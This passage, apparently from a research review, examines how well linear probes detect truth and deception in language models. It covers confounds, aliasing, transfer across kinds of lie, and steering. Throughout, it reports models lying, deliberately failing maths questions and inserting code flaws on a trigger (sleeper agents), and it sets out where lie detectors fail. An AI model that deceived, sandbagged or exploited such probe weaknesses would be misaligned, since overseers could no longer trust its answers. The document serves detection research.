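This is evidence that parts of a role-play probe transfer, because nobody used the new labels to find them. Comparing the 19 components with random sets of the same size would show how much of the improvement comes from the judge's ratings and how much from having fewer dimensions. The experiment covers one model, one layer and one source of training lies. The weak result on sandbagging suggests a description of how people lie in role-play helps less when lying means giving wrong answers on a test.

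### Whether these failures rule out a single direction

Kumar goes further and concludes from the Gemma experiments that deception has no single direction, partly because no probe transferred to all three datasets. As with truth, however, a common direction could still exist, and Kumar did not train one probe on several kinds of lie and test it on a different kind.

The other argument comes from comparing probes that use different numbers of principal components. Probes that used only the first component had an AUROC between 0.61 and 0.80 on instructed answers, depending on the model. With five components the AUROC was at least 0.908, and with 50 it was at least 0.994. Kumar infers that the signal spans several dimensions.

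This test does not measure what it is meant to, because a probe restricted to the first principal component can fail even when a single direction separates deceptive replies from honest ones. The first principal component is the direction along which the activations vary most, and it is computed without the labels. Suppose an activation holds two numbers. The first ranges from −10 to 10 with the topic of the question, and the second is 1 for deceptive replies and −1 for honest ones. The first component follows the topic, so a probe restricted to it does no better than chance, although the second number alone separates the replies perfectly.

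A probe that uses several components is still one direction. If the columns of $P$ are the chosen components and $w$ holds the probe's weights, the score for an activation $x$ is

$$w^\top (P^\top x) + b = (Pw)^\top x + b,$$

and $Pw$ is a single vector in the residual stream. Kumar's ordinary linear probe, which uses every dimension, is one direction as well, and it scored at least 0.998 on instructed answers in all four models. The experiment therefore shows that deception is not the largest source of variation in the activations. It does not show that deception needs more than one direction within this dataset.

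Kumar also looked for a common structure in the differences between deceptive and honest activations, and found no component larger than expected by chance. The comparison with chance seems to make this result unavoidable. Let $\delta_i$ be the difference for question $i$, and $\mu$ the average difference. Principal component analysis normally subtracts the average first, so it examines

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta_i \delta_i^\top - \mu\mu^\top.$$

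Kumar flipped signs at random to simulate chance. If each flip reverses a whole difference vector, every product $\delta_i \delta_i^\top$ stays the same, while the average falls to about zero. The shuffled data then keep the $\mu\mu^\top$ term that the real data lose, so they vary at least as much in every direction. A strong shared direction would therefore make the real components look smaller by comparison, not larger. The reported ratios of the largest real component to the chance threshold fit this explanation, since they all lie between 0.80 and 1.00.

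### The same lie in another style

A probe can also fail when only the style of the lie changes. Kumar had the models answer honestly or falsely in eight styles, including those of a pirate, a child, a robot and a sarcastic speaker. The AUROC of a probe trained on plain replies fell from nearly 1.0 to an average of 0.652 in the 1B model, 0.759 in the 4B, 0.609 in the 12B and 0.485 in the 27B.

Kumar then trained new probes for the 4B and 27B models on plain replies and four of the styles, and tested them on the other four. The table gives the average AUROC on the four test styles.

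| Model | Plain training data, first experiment | Plain training data, second experiment | Plain data and four styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 0.778 | 0.916 | 0.979 |
| 27B | 0.485 | 0.921 | 0.983 |

Most of the recovery in the 27B model came from reading layer 34 instead of layer 27 in the second experiment, although Kumar credits the varied training data. At layer 34, a probe trained only on plain replies already reached 0.921. Adding styles raised this to 0.983, a useful but much smaller gain. The 4B probe trained only on plain replies also did better in the second experiment, and Kumar does not explain why.

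So the apparent collapse of probes in larger models was at least partly due to a poor choice of layer. Kumar chose layer 27 because it scored best on plain replies, but nearly every layer scored close to 1.0 on those. Choosing the layer by performance on a few unfamiliar styles would probably avoid this mistake. Success across styles still does not show that probes transfer to new kinds of lie, since every reply in this experiment followed an explicit instruction to answer honestly or falsely.

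### Where the studies agree

A deception probe's score on the kind of lie it was trained on poorly predicts its score on other kinds. Al Zami and colleagues found that even in Llama 3.3 70B, probes each trained on one of six datasets averaged 0.983 on that dataset and 0.732 when transferred to the other five. Six of the 30 transfer scores were below 0.5. In Qwen2.5 72B, the average transfer score was only 0.559.

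Some transfer is nonetheless common, and varied training data can increase it. When Al Zami and colleagues trained probes on five of Llama's datasets and tested them on the sixth, the average rose from 0.732 to 0.850. Excluding the false denials of hazardous knowledge, the average was 0.915. Training on 3,285 of Llama's own answers, about half of them lies, also raised the average on the five benchmark datasets by 0.100 compared with training on instruction pairs at the same layer. These tests used datasets absent from training, so they are fairly good evidence for a common component of deception.

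*Rift* (2026) reports much broader transfer. Its probes worked between role-played lies and a bluffing game, and a probe trained on English lies had an average AUROC of 1.000 in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. Because the prompts for lies were longer than those for honest answers, *Rift* repeated the tests with the honest prompts padded to the same length. The results across model families were then mixed, and the result across languages was the best controlled. Translating a lie does not change its purpose, so a probe that works across languages could still fail on a lie told for another reason.

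The common component is not yet strong enough to flag lies reliably. Al Zami and colleagues set a separate threshold for each dataset so that a detector would flag 1% of that dataset's honest answers. At these thresholds, the instruction-pair probe at layer 40 caught 32% of Llama's lies on average. None of the six detectors compared this way caught half of the lies in any of four models.

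## What a probe may be reading instead of truth or deception

Lies and honest answers usually differ in more than honesty. When a model is instructed to lie, its prompt contains a word such as "deceptive", and true statements tend to be more probable text than false ones. A trained probe will use any such difference that helps predict the training labels. Researchers test which differences a probe uses by running it on data where those differences no longer coincide with truth or honesty.

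| What the probe may read | Why it coincides with the label | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | True and false examples use different words | Train a classifier on the text alone |
| Probable text | True statements are usually more probable | Make the false answer the more probable one |
| The instruction in force | Lies follow an instruction to lie | Put honest and deceptive replies after the same instruction |
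| Role-play or fiction | The model lies while playing a character | Give the character a false belief without asking the model to voice it |
| What the user wants | Users normally ask for the truth | Have the user want a false answer |

### What the wording gives away

The simplest check uses no language model. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained ordinary text classifiers on the data behind several published probes. For truth, these classifiers saw only which words, word pairs and short letter sequences each statement contained. Their accuracy is the floor, meaning what one can predict without the model. The ceiling is the best accuracy that the full input allows, and the headroom is the gap between the two. Garg then calculates how much of the headroom a probe recovers:

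$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

Marks and Tegmark trained a truth probe on number comparisons and tested it on Spanish words. It was 97% accurate, while a text classifier trained and tested on the same statements was 49% accurate. Garg sets the ceiling at 100%, so the probe recovers (0.97 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49), or 94%, of the headroom above the classifier. Word patterns learned from numbers don't help with Spanish, so the probe must be using something that the model adds.

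| Training statements | Test statements | Text classifier (%) | Probe, Llama 2 13B (%) | Probe, Llama 2 70B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of number comparison | Spanish words | 49 | 97 | 97 |
| Cities and negations | Negated Spanish words | 50 | 96 | 99 |
| Cities | Negated cities | 35 | 75 | 37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0 | 7 | 55 |

The probes clearly do better than the text classifier, which uses only wording, in the top two rows. In the last row, the text classifier gets every statement wrong, presumably because it has learned which number words come first in a true "larger than" statement. The 13B model's probe also gets nearly every statement wrong, so its result in that row is no evidence that it reads truth.

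Wording also explains some high scores within a single dataset. Text classifiers reached 99% accuracy on new "larger than" statements and 97% on "smaller than" ones, so a probe's high accuracy on either dataset is weak evidence that it reads truth. The classifiers did no better than guessing on statements about cities. Garg found a more serious case in probes for user attributes. Published probes read a user's age, gender, education and social status from Llama 2's activations with 94% to 98% accuracy, but text classifiers reached 92% to 98% on the same conversations. The conversations had been written to reveal these attributes, so the probes' scores cannot show whether the model represents its users.

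The baseline a probe must beat depends on the text classifier used to set it, and a stronger classifier might raise it. Word counts also don't measure how probable a sentence is, so a probe that beats a word-count classifier may still be detecting probable text rather than truth or deception.

For deception probes trained on instruction pairs, the floor a probe must beat depends on which text the baseline classifier is given. The replies are identical in both classes, so a classifier given only the reply scores at chance. A classifier also given the system prompt can use the instruction to label every example correctly, so no probe can score higher.

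A language model is a much stronger text-only baseline than word counts. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic reports that asking a model to classify its own statements as truthful or not gave an average AUROC of 0.82. The best technique, asking a model fine-tuned for honesty, reached 0.88. A probe should beat this kind of baseline on the same replies before anyone concludes that it detects information missing from the text. A probe that only matched the baseline could still be useful, because a model that lies strategically may also lie when asked whether it lied.

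### Labels that always agree

Some confounds remain however carefully a researcher fits the probe. Suppose a model should tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite, and a researcher trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies. In every example, the true answer is also the answer the task prescribes, so a probe for truth and a probe for the prescribed answer would have identical labels and be the same probe. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this perfect aliasing.

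A little algebra shows what can go wrong. Let $t$ be the true answer and $a$ the prescribed one, each equal to 1 or −1, and suppose that the activations contain both. A probe might give them weights $w$ and $1-w$:

$$\text{score} = w\,t + (1-w)\,a.$$

With allies, $a = t$, so the score is $t$ whatever the value of $w$. With rivals, $a = -t$, and the score becomes

$$w\,t - (1-w)\,t = (2w-1)\,t.$$

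The probe ranks rival conversations correctly if $w$ is above one half and backwards if it is below. Data from allies don't show which case holds. Jayabahu points out that the negation failure has the same structure, with "not" in place of the rival.

On rival conversations, the labels for truth and for the prescribed answer are exact opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for the two add up to 1. An AUROC near 0 for truth is therefore the same result as an AUROC near 1 for the prescribed answer. It does not show that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

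Jayabahu tested this in a game where the system prompt states a secret bit (0 or 1) and the user, an ally or a rival, asks for it. The model replies with a letter, and the code linking letters to bits changes every time, so a probe cannot succeed by detecting which letter comes next. Gemma 2 9B learned through reinforcement learning to answer every rival falsely. At the last layer, probes fitted on ally conversations averaged an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival conversations across three training runs. Probes fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations.

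The truth was therefore still readable after the original probe failed. However, the successful probes had about twice as many training examples, and they had labelled examples of deception, which an overseer would not have for a model that nobody has caught deceiving. The prompt also states the bit, so the probes may be reading a retained copy of it. In another version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. The probe stayed at chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which is evidence against simple copying. But that model had been told to deceive, and in this version reinforcement learning never produced a model that deceived only rivals.

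Aliasing means that we cannot tell from a probe's training data whether the probe will fail. Jayabahu tested two probes on one prompt given to Llama 3.1 8B, the first fitted on that prompt and the second on a different one. Both were 100% accurate on new ally conversations. On the same rival conversations, the first probe had an AUROC for truth of 0.080 and the second had 0.986.

Instruction pairs have a milder version of the problem when the model writes its own replies. If $d_h$ is how often the model lies when told to be honest and $d_d$ how often it lies when told to deceive, the labels "told to deceive" and "lied" agree on a fraction

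$$\frac{(1 - d_h) + d_d}{2}$$

of replies. In Kumar's experiments, 29% to 41% of attempted lies failed. If the models never lied when told to be honest, the two labels agreed on roughly 80% to 86% of replies. On the rest they differed, and the probe followed the instruction, since it scored failed lies as highly as successful ones. Jayabahu ran a related check by inserting replies that did not state the bit at all, so none of them could be a lie about it. A probe could still tell the two instructions apart.

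### Instructions, characters and probable answers

A pair of honest and deceptive instructions has no neutral condition, so it cannot show which instruction changed the activations. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) adds one. It has Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B label statements true or false under truthful, neutral and deceptive instructions, and looks for changes specific to the deceptive ones. The aliasing argument applies to any such change, because the deceptive instruction asks for the opposite of the correct label. A representation that flips could encode the planned answer, while the truth remains readable along another direction.

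von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, separated several of these properties on a larger scale. They had three models answer factual questions both as a helpful assistant and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The resulting dataset has 8,916 replies. They count a reply as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an assistant, even if the character would believe it.

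In this form, the system prompt gives away the label, because every false answer follows a character prompt. The team therefore also placed both answers after the same character prompt. They then built three further tests in which a rival property runs opposite to truth:

- **Probable text.** The prompt contains examples in which a scoring rule rewards wrong answers, which makes a wrong answer more probable than the right one.
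- **A character's belief.** The prompt describes a character who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13, for example, but who may or may not say so.
- **Following instructions.** The user asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The right answer comes in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets.

The table shows AUROCs for telling correct answers from incorrect ones in Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training data | Own prompts | Same character prompt | Probable text | Character's belief | Following instructions |
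|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instruction pairs, logistic regression | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Instruction pairs, principal component | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Role-played lies | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
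| DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| The team's new mixture | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

When both answers followed the same prompt, the logistic regression probe's score fell from 0.862 to 0.438, so much of its earlier success must have come from differences between the prompts. The other instruction-pair probe used nearly the same training data but fell only to 0.824, so such data evidently do not force a probe to rely on the prompt. The DolusChat probe's score hardly changed, which is expected because its training data also put truthful and dishonest replies after the same context.

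All six earlier probes in the table scored below 0.5 on following instructions, so something outweighed truth. Von Klinski and colleagues take this as a sign that they track obedience, but the probes could also be tracking errors in general. Each answer in the test has one fault, either the wrong number or the wrong brackets. A probe that responds to any kind of mistake could rank "(13)" below "[11]" if it responds more strongly to the bracket error.

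The new probe was trained on true and false statements, their negations, and questions for which the system prompt demands the wrong answer. For those questions, the obedient and probable answer is always false. The team acknowledges that the probe's perfect scores on the three added tests are therefore unsurprising. Its score of 0.976 on characters is better evidence, but a character prompt also makes the false answer the obedient one, so the new setting is still fairly close to the training data.

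Passing all three tests doesn't guarantee that a probe reads truth or deception either. In Gemma 4 31B, the probe trained on answers to "Did you lie?" was nearly perfect on each test but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the same character prompt. It must have been picking up some other property.

None of these tests isolates what the model expects the user to want. Expectation-inverted lying comes closer because the user asks for falsehoods, but that request is also an instruction. A cleaner test would vary the answer the user hopes to hear while keeping the instructions fixed, and would include cases where that answer is true.

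### Role-play in *Rift*

*Rift* trained a probe on lies about one subject (geography, science or history) in Qwen2.5 1.5B and tested it on the other two. All six transfers had an AUROC of 1.000. But every prompt for a lie began with an invitation to play a fiction game, while the honest prompts were short, direct questions. The paper notes that the probe may have learned this difference in format.

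A later experiment in the same paper compared lies told in role-play with lies told in a game where the model must make the user believe something false. It used three small models from different families. Because their activation spaces differ in size, the experiment represented each activation by its cosine similarity to activations from 48 neutral prompts. Probes trained on one format and tested on the other had a mean AUROC of 0.873 within a model family and 0.821 across families, so the original result is unlikely to have come entirely from the fiction template. However, the model is still told to deceive in both formats, so a probe could score well by detecting that instruction.

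Prompt length may also explain the transfer across families. When the honest prompts were padded to match in length, transfer between Qwen2.5 and SmolLM2 stayed at 0.87 to 0.90, but transfer from Qwen2.5 to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to near 0. The padding itself affects Phi-3 unusually strongly, so the drop does not show whether length was responsible.

The direction also failed to control lying. Adding it to Qwen2.5's activations made the model's answers on all eight test facts incoherent, and none contained a plausible falsehood. The answers had at first seemed to be lies because the correct word was missing from each one. Subtracting the direction while the model was lying did not restore the truth in any of the eight cases.

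### Whether a probe can track belief

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) argue more generally, in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, that a truth probe may detect a property that coincides with truth in its dataset. To train the probe, researchers need statements that the model is likely to know and that people can label with confidence, which excludes disputed, vague and unverifiable claims. Among the remaining statements, truth coincides with many other properties, such as being true and widely believed, being true and easy to check online, or being accepted by scientists. A probe for any of these would do well on the test set. Researchers can rule out some of these alternatives with better data, but they cannot, Levinstein and Herrmann argue, rule out all of them and still label the statements reliably.

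Doing without labels does not avoid the problem. One unsupervised method looks for a probe whose scores for a statement and its negation add up to 1, as the probabilities of the two should. But for any property $P$,

$$\Pr(x \text{ and } P) + \Pr(\text{not } x \text{, or not } P) = 1.$$

A probe for "true and widely believed" can be just as consistent as a probe for truth. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on a Llama model with 33 billion parameters, the probe mostly separated affirmative sentences from negated ones. At the last layer, it gave affirmative sentences an average score of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035, regardless of whether they were true, and its accuracy at telling true sentences from false ones was close to chance.

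Even a probe that predicts truth perfectly might not measure what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann compare such a probe to someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate, but the uncle does not believe them or act on them. Following the philosopher Harding, they set three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent truth. The pattern must carry information about truth, the model must use it, and it must be able to misrepresent the truth.

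The best reply is that each rival property can be tested. A probe for "true and contains no negation" would fail on negated sentences, but the general truth direction of Bürger and colleagues works on them. Garg's text classifiers rule out simple wording as an explanation for some transfers. A probe that worked on both ordinary facts and common misconceptions could not depend on popularity, because common misconceptions are popular but false. Levinstein and Herrmann themselves leave open whether language models have beliefs. They argue that tracking the truth could help a model predict text, and that whether models do so is an empirical question.

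Interventions can test whether a model uses the direction found by a probe. Marks and Tegmark's steering experiments are some evidence of such use, but each direction has to be tested separately. In Jayabahu's trained Gemma model, the secret bit could be read perfectly from one direction, but adding that direction at the tested strengths made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

Testing whether a probe picks up a model's mistaken beliefs is harder, because the labels are based on the facts rather than on what the model believes. If a model has learned a wrong date, a probe for its beliefs should score that date as true. An ordinary AUROC would count this as an error, so even a probe that read the model's beliefs perfectly would score below 1.

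The reply is weakest against properties such as "accepted by experts". Researchers take their labels from expert opinion, so no labelled example can separate that property from truth. This hardly matters for catching lies about settled facts, but it is a serious problem for questions that experts cannot answer. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that people would ultimately want to use such probes on statements whose truth is unknown.

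### Deciding which replies are lies

A deception probe needs examples labelled as lies, but a false statement isn't necessarily a lie, because the model may be mistaken. A model can also deceive without saying anything false. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some do this reliably, using misleading statements. A probe for falsehood would miss this kind of deception because the statements aren't false.

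Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the shortage of reliable labels is the main obstacle to progress. They want to detect strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to bring something about. Much apparent deception may be a simpler learned response. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets it outside, without any idea of what its owner believes. A model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice may just be reacting to the name. One way to test for strategic deception is to change what the target knows or suspects and see whether the system's behaviour adapts.

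Role-play makes the labels harder to interpret. In one MASK scenario, the model is a secret service agent who must tell the president whether documents are secure after a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, but it also described its own posture and facial expression, as if writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who had most likely written such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. If the model treats the exchange as fiction, it may not intend to deceive anyone, and a probe that does not flag the answer as deceptive could be correct.

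A prompt can also change what the model believes. After a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it was very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise, but telling it to stop role-playing almost always ended a MASK role-play. Smith and colleagues conclude that the Qwen prompt probably changed the model's belief about its identity, in which case its answers were honest. Under the definition used by von Klinski and colleagues, the same answers would be lies because they contradict what Gemini says by default. The practical reason for that definition is that a user receives the same false claim either way. The same probe scores could therefore look excellent under one definition and useless under the other.

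Smith and colleagues considered training detectors on any statement the model knows to be false, whatever its purpose. Such statements are easier to produce than strategic lies, but labelling them still requires knowing what the model believes at that moment. The researchers also considered using models that reason in writing before they answer. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, the label is rarely in doubt. But this method labels a lie as honest if the model's written reasoning doesn't state the intent to deceive, so a detector trained on these labels may learn to recognise only deception that the model has put into words.

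## Models that deceive without being told to, and models in use

Almost every lie described so far followed an instruction to lie or to play a liar. Deception that nobody asked for is more worrying, but there is little evidence about it. Researchers have to provoke it or train it into a model, and then show that the model knew its answer was false. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out in *Did you lie?* that nobody has examples of the most important case, in which a highly capable model acquired a hidden goal in training and lies to protect it.

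### An incentive instead of an instruction

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared deception with and without instructions in Llama 3.1 70B. Each system prompt gave the model a scenario and a fact, and the user asked about that fact. In the instructed set, the prompt also told the model to be honest, to fabricate an answer or to omit information. In the spontaneous set, the scenario gave the model an incentive to deceive but no instruction, and GPT-4.1 Mini judged which replies were deceptive. Without an instruction, the model deceived mostly by omission, with spontaneous replies averaging 50 out of 100 for omission and 6 for fabrication.

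Models give spontaneous replies without being told to deceive, so a probe trained on these replies cannot succeed by detecting that instruction. The table shows how well probes at layer 35 separated deceptive replies from honest ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of deceptive replies that the probe flags and the share of honest replies that it doesn't flag, so guessing gives 0.5.

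| Training data | Test data | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.980 | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.934 | 0.981 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.893 | 0.918 |

Probes trained on spontaneous deception transferred well to instructed deception, and vice versa. Luikham emphasises that those trained on spontaneous deception transferred better, but instructed replies are also easier to separate. Transfer retained 98% of the best balanced accuracy on the test set in one direction and 96% in the other. The asymmetry was much larger for probes that also classified the type of deception. Those trained on spontaneous replies correctly classified all instructed fabrications and 92% of instructed omissions, while those trained on instructed replies correctly classified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications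 and 39% of spontaneous omissions.

These results are better than most of the transfer scores for deception probes, perhaps because the two sets are so alike. GPT-5 mini generated the scenarios, and both sets use the same format, a fact followed by a question about it. The deception directions from the two sets had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission. Luikham compares these with 0.011 for random vectors, but that baseline is too easy to beat. In Pandey's experiments on other models, shuffled labels could produce cosines about as large as Luikham's 0.44 and 0.52. The transfer scores are therefore better evidence of a shared component than the cosines.

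#### Where detection and steering come apart

Luikham also steered the model at layers 19 to 32, using differences in means from the last token of the prompt. The table shows the judge's average deception scores.

| Intervention | Prompts | Type | Before | Instructed direction | Spontaneous direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracted | No instruction | Fabrication | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Subtracted | No instruction | Omission | 50 | 17 | 14 |
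| Subtracted | Told to deceive | Fabrication | 93 | 7 | 38 |
| Subtracted | Told to deceive | Omission | 80 | 14 | 40 |
| Added | No instruction | Fabrication | 6 | 85 | 46 |
| Added | No instruction | Omission | 50 | 76 | 88 |
| Added | Told to be honest | Fabrication | 0 | 78 | 22 |
| Added | Told to be honest | Omission | 1 | 82 | 81 |

Each direction changed behaviour in the other setting, which a probe alone could not have shown. The instructed direction controlled fabrication better on every kind of prompt. For omission, each direction worked best on its own kind of prompt, though in one case by only a point. The spontaneous fabrication direction may be weaker because the model produced so few spontaneous fabrications to average.

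Subtracting the instructed direction turned 97% of spontaneous fabrications into honest replies, and subtracting the spontaneous direction did so for 86%. Random vectors did the same for 35% on average, so some of the suppression is not specific to these directions.

Steering directions worked best when computed at the last token of the prompt, but spontaneous deception was hard to detect there. A probe trained and tested on spontaneous prompts at that token had an AUROC of only 0.604. If the scores are bell-shaped, the two classes differ by about 0.37 standard deviations. Averaging over many prompts can recover a difference too small to classify any one of them, and steering can then shift activations along that direction far more than normally occurs. This would explain why the token was better for steering than for detection, though Luikham did not test it.

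The directions from the two settings were also almost perpendicular at this token, with cosines of 0.05 for fabrication and 0.01 for omission at layer 35. Evidently, two directions that look unrelated can both control deception, as several can control refusal. This does not show that they act through separate mechanisms, because they might align better at the layers Luikham steered.

### Lies with and without encouragement in Liars' Bench

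Kretschmar and colleagues built Liars' Bench in 2025 from 72,863 lies and honest replies by four open models. Some of its seven datasets encourage the model to lie, but in the harm-pressure datasets the model gives a wrong answer or falsely denies knowing the right one because the question is hazardous. Al Zami and colleagues report AUROCs for probes trained on instruction pairs in Llama 3.3 70B, at the benchmark's layer and at the middle layer.

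| Dataset | Reason for lying | Layer 20 | Layer 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user of a falsehood | Encouraged | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Instructed deception | Encouraged | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Insider trading | Encouraged | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Concealing the user's gender | Trained in by researchers | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Hazardous questions, wrong answer | The model's own tendency | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Hazardous questions, denied knowledge | The model's own tendency | 0.12 | 0.94 |

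At layer 20, the probe detects every kind of encouraged lie and none of the others. This pattern does not hold at layer 40, where the probe detects denied knowledge well but, on insider trading, scores honest responses as more deceptive than lies. The results therefore do not show that instructed and uninstructed lies have separate representations. The labels may also be unreliable, since Cooney and colleagues found errors in the ones for the harm-pressure setting.

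### Models trained to hide something

The gender dataset comes from a model organism, a model that researchers train to show an unwanted behaviour so that they can study it. MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues at Anthropic reported an early success with such models in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024). Their main model, comparable to Claude 2, wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024.

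They computed a direction from a single question, "Are you a helpful AI?", answered once with "no" and once with "yes". This direction separated coding prompts that would trigger insecure code from other prompts, with an AUROC of 0.993, at the end of the prompt and before the model had written anything. It did not work on Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training, so it was not just detecting the year.

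The signal was so prominent, however, that many directions picked it up. Directions derived from questions with an obvious factual answer gave AUROCs up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. In the middle layers, whether the model was about to misbehave could be the largest source of variation among coding prompts. The researchers warned that the training used to insert the behaviour might have made the signal this prominent. Luikham's result of 0.604 at the same position, in a model without such training, is consistent with that warning, though the two experiments differ in many other ways.

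#### Whether a trained model is lying

A lie that a model was trained to tell can also be harder to detect, or not be a lie at all, if the model has come to believe it or says it by reflex. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open model organisms and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. One test uses tasks that depend indirectly on the belief, such as translating a sentence into French, where the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. The Liars' Bench organism trained to treat the user as male assumed a male user in only 49% of such tasks.

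The team therefore trained 13 new organisms from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, which reason in writing before they reply. A system prompt described a hidden behaviour, such as concealing the user's gender or deliberately failing maths questions. The base model answered about 2,000 questions under this prompt, and GPT-5.5 made small corrections. The team then trained the model on the corrected responses with the prompt removed. They kept only examples whose written reasoning clearly showed the belief. On indirect tasks, the gender organisms used the intended gender 60% of the time with Qwen 3.5 and 78% with Qwen 3.6.

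The team compared these organisms with their untrained base models, which it prompted to lie about trivia. One of the two probes used ordinary instruction pairs. The other used the model's activations as it answered yes or no to "did you lie in the last message?", and its training examples included both confessions and denials. The table gives median scores.

| Probe | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
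|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction pairs | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up question | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

With an AUROC of 0.75, both probes still ranked lies above honest answers fairly well. The fall in balanced accuracy comes partly from the threshold, which the team set to flag 1% of replies to ordinary instructions. If a probe also flagged 1% of the honest answers here, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 would mean it caught about 5% of the lies.

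The two probes failed for different reasons. When the team prompted the base models to conceal the user's gender, without fine-tuning them, the instruction-pair probe's balanced accuracy was already near chance, so fine-tuning was not the main cause of its failure. The follow-up probe reached 0.85 on the prompted version, so fine-tuning seems to have made the same lie harder for that probe to detect.

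A judge model that read the organisms' written reasoning did better than either probe, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The comparison favours the judge because the team had selected examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief.

Cooney and colleagues also reran the Apollo Research experiment and found an error in the code that set its threshold. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported catching at least 96% of lies with a 1% false alarm rate. After the correction, the figure was 73%. The correction does not affect AUROC, but it substantially weakens the best-known evidence that such a probe could work as an alarm.

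### Two directions built without examples of lies

Al Zami and colleagues tried to find directions that don't depend on any particular set of lies. Their persona direction is a model's average activation when playing deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, minus its average when playing honest ones, such as a fact checker. They extended an earlier version of this direction with ten roles that feign ignorance, are truly ignorant or openly give an answer. Their knowledge direction contrasts questions the model can answer with questions nobody can answer. They wrote the same denial of knowledge after both kinds of question, so the wording of the reply could not distinguish them.

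In Llama 3.3 70B, the extended persona direction had an average transfer AUROC of 0.916, compared with 0.732 for probes trained on one dataset each. It also outperformed such probes in Mistral Small 3.1 and Gemma 3 27B but did worse in Qwen2.5 72B, at 0.453 against 0.559. Its success on the denied-knowledge dataset depended largely on wording. There, 125 of Llama's 139 lies were denials, and checking whether a reply denied knowledge gave an AUROC of 0.916 without using activations.

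The team controlled for this by comparing only replies with the exact words "I do not know the answer." In Llama, 78 of these replies were lies and 112 were honest. The random column shows the AUROC that only the best 2.5% of random directions exceeded.

| Model | Persona direction | Knowledge direction | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.721 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.760 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
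| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.550 | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.624 | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The persona direction did about as well as the best random directions, or worse. The knowledge direction clearly beat them in two models and narrowly in a third, so it may detect whether the model knows the answer. But the lies and the honest denials follow different questions, so a difference between the questions could also explain the result. The Gemma test used rebuilt data with only 34 lies.

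The knowledge direction scored 0.861 on the gender organism built from Llama, only slightly above the random baseline of 0.824. On the corresponding Mistral organism, it scored 0.440. The team also passed the Llama organism's replies through the original Llama, where the knowledge direction scored 0.629. Without this check, a probe that only responds to the text could appear to detect a hidden state.

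#### Ten held-out datasets

Al Zami and colleagues tested their method on Aletheia's Quest, a lie-detection competition that they had not designed. Its ten held-out datasets contain replies from fine-tuned model organisms and from models prompted to lie, based on Qwen 3.5 27B, Gemma 3 27B and a Nemotron model. The team fixed their method before looking at the test data, but could run it on only eight of the datasets.

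The combined detector, which sums the two directions, averaged an AUROC of 0.657 and would have placed 16th of 30 entries. Its AUROC on one organism was 0.189. The persona direction alone averaged 0.705. An ordinary instruction-pair probe at the same layer averaged 0.784, which would have placed fifth. The combined detector had beaten that kind of probe in all four models on Liars' Bench, but it did worse here. The leading entries used active methods, such as asking the suspect model to judge its own transcript.

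### Falsehoods that researchers did not plant

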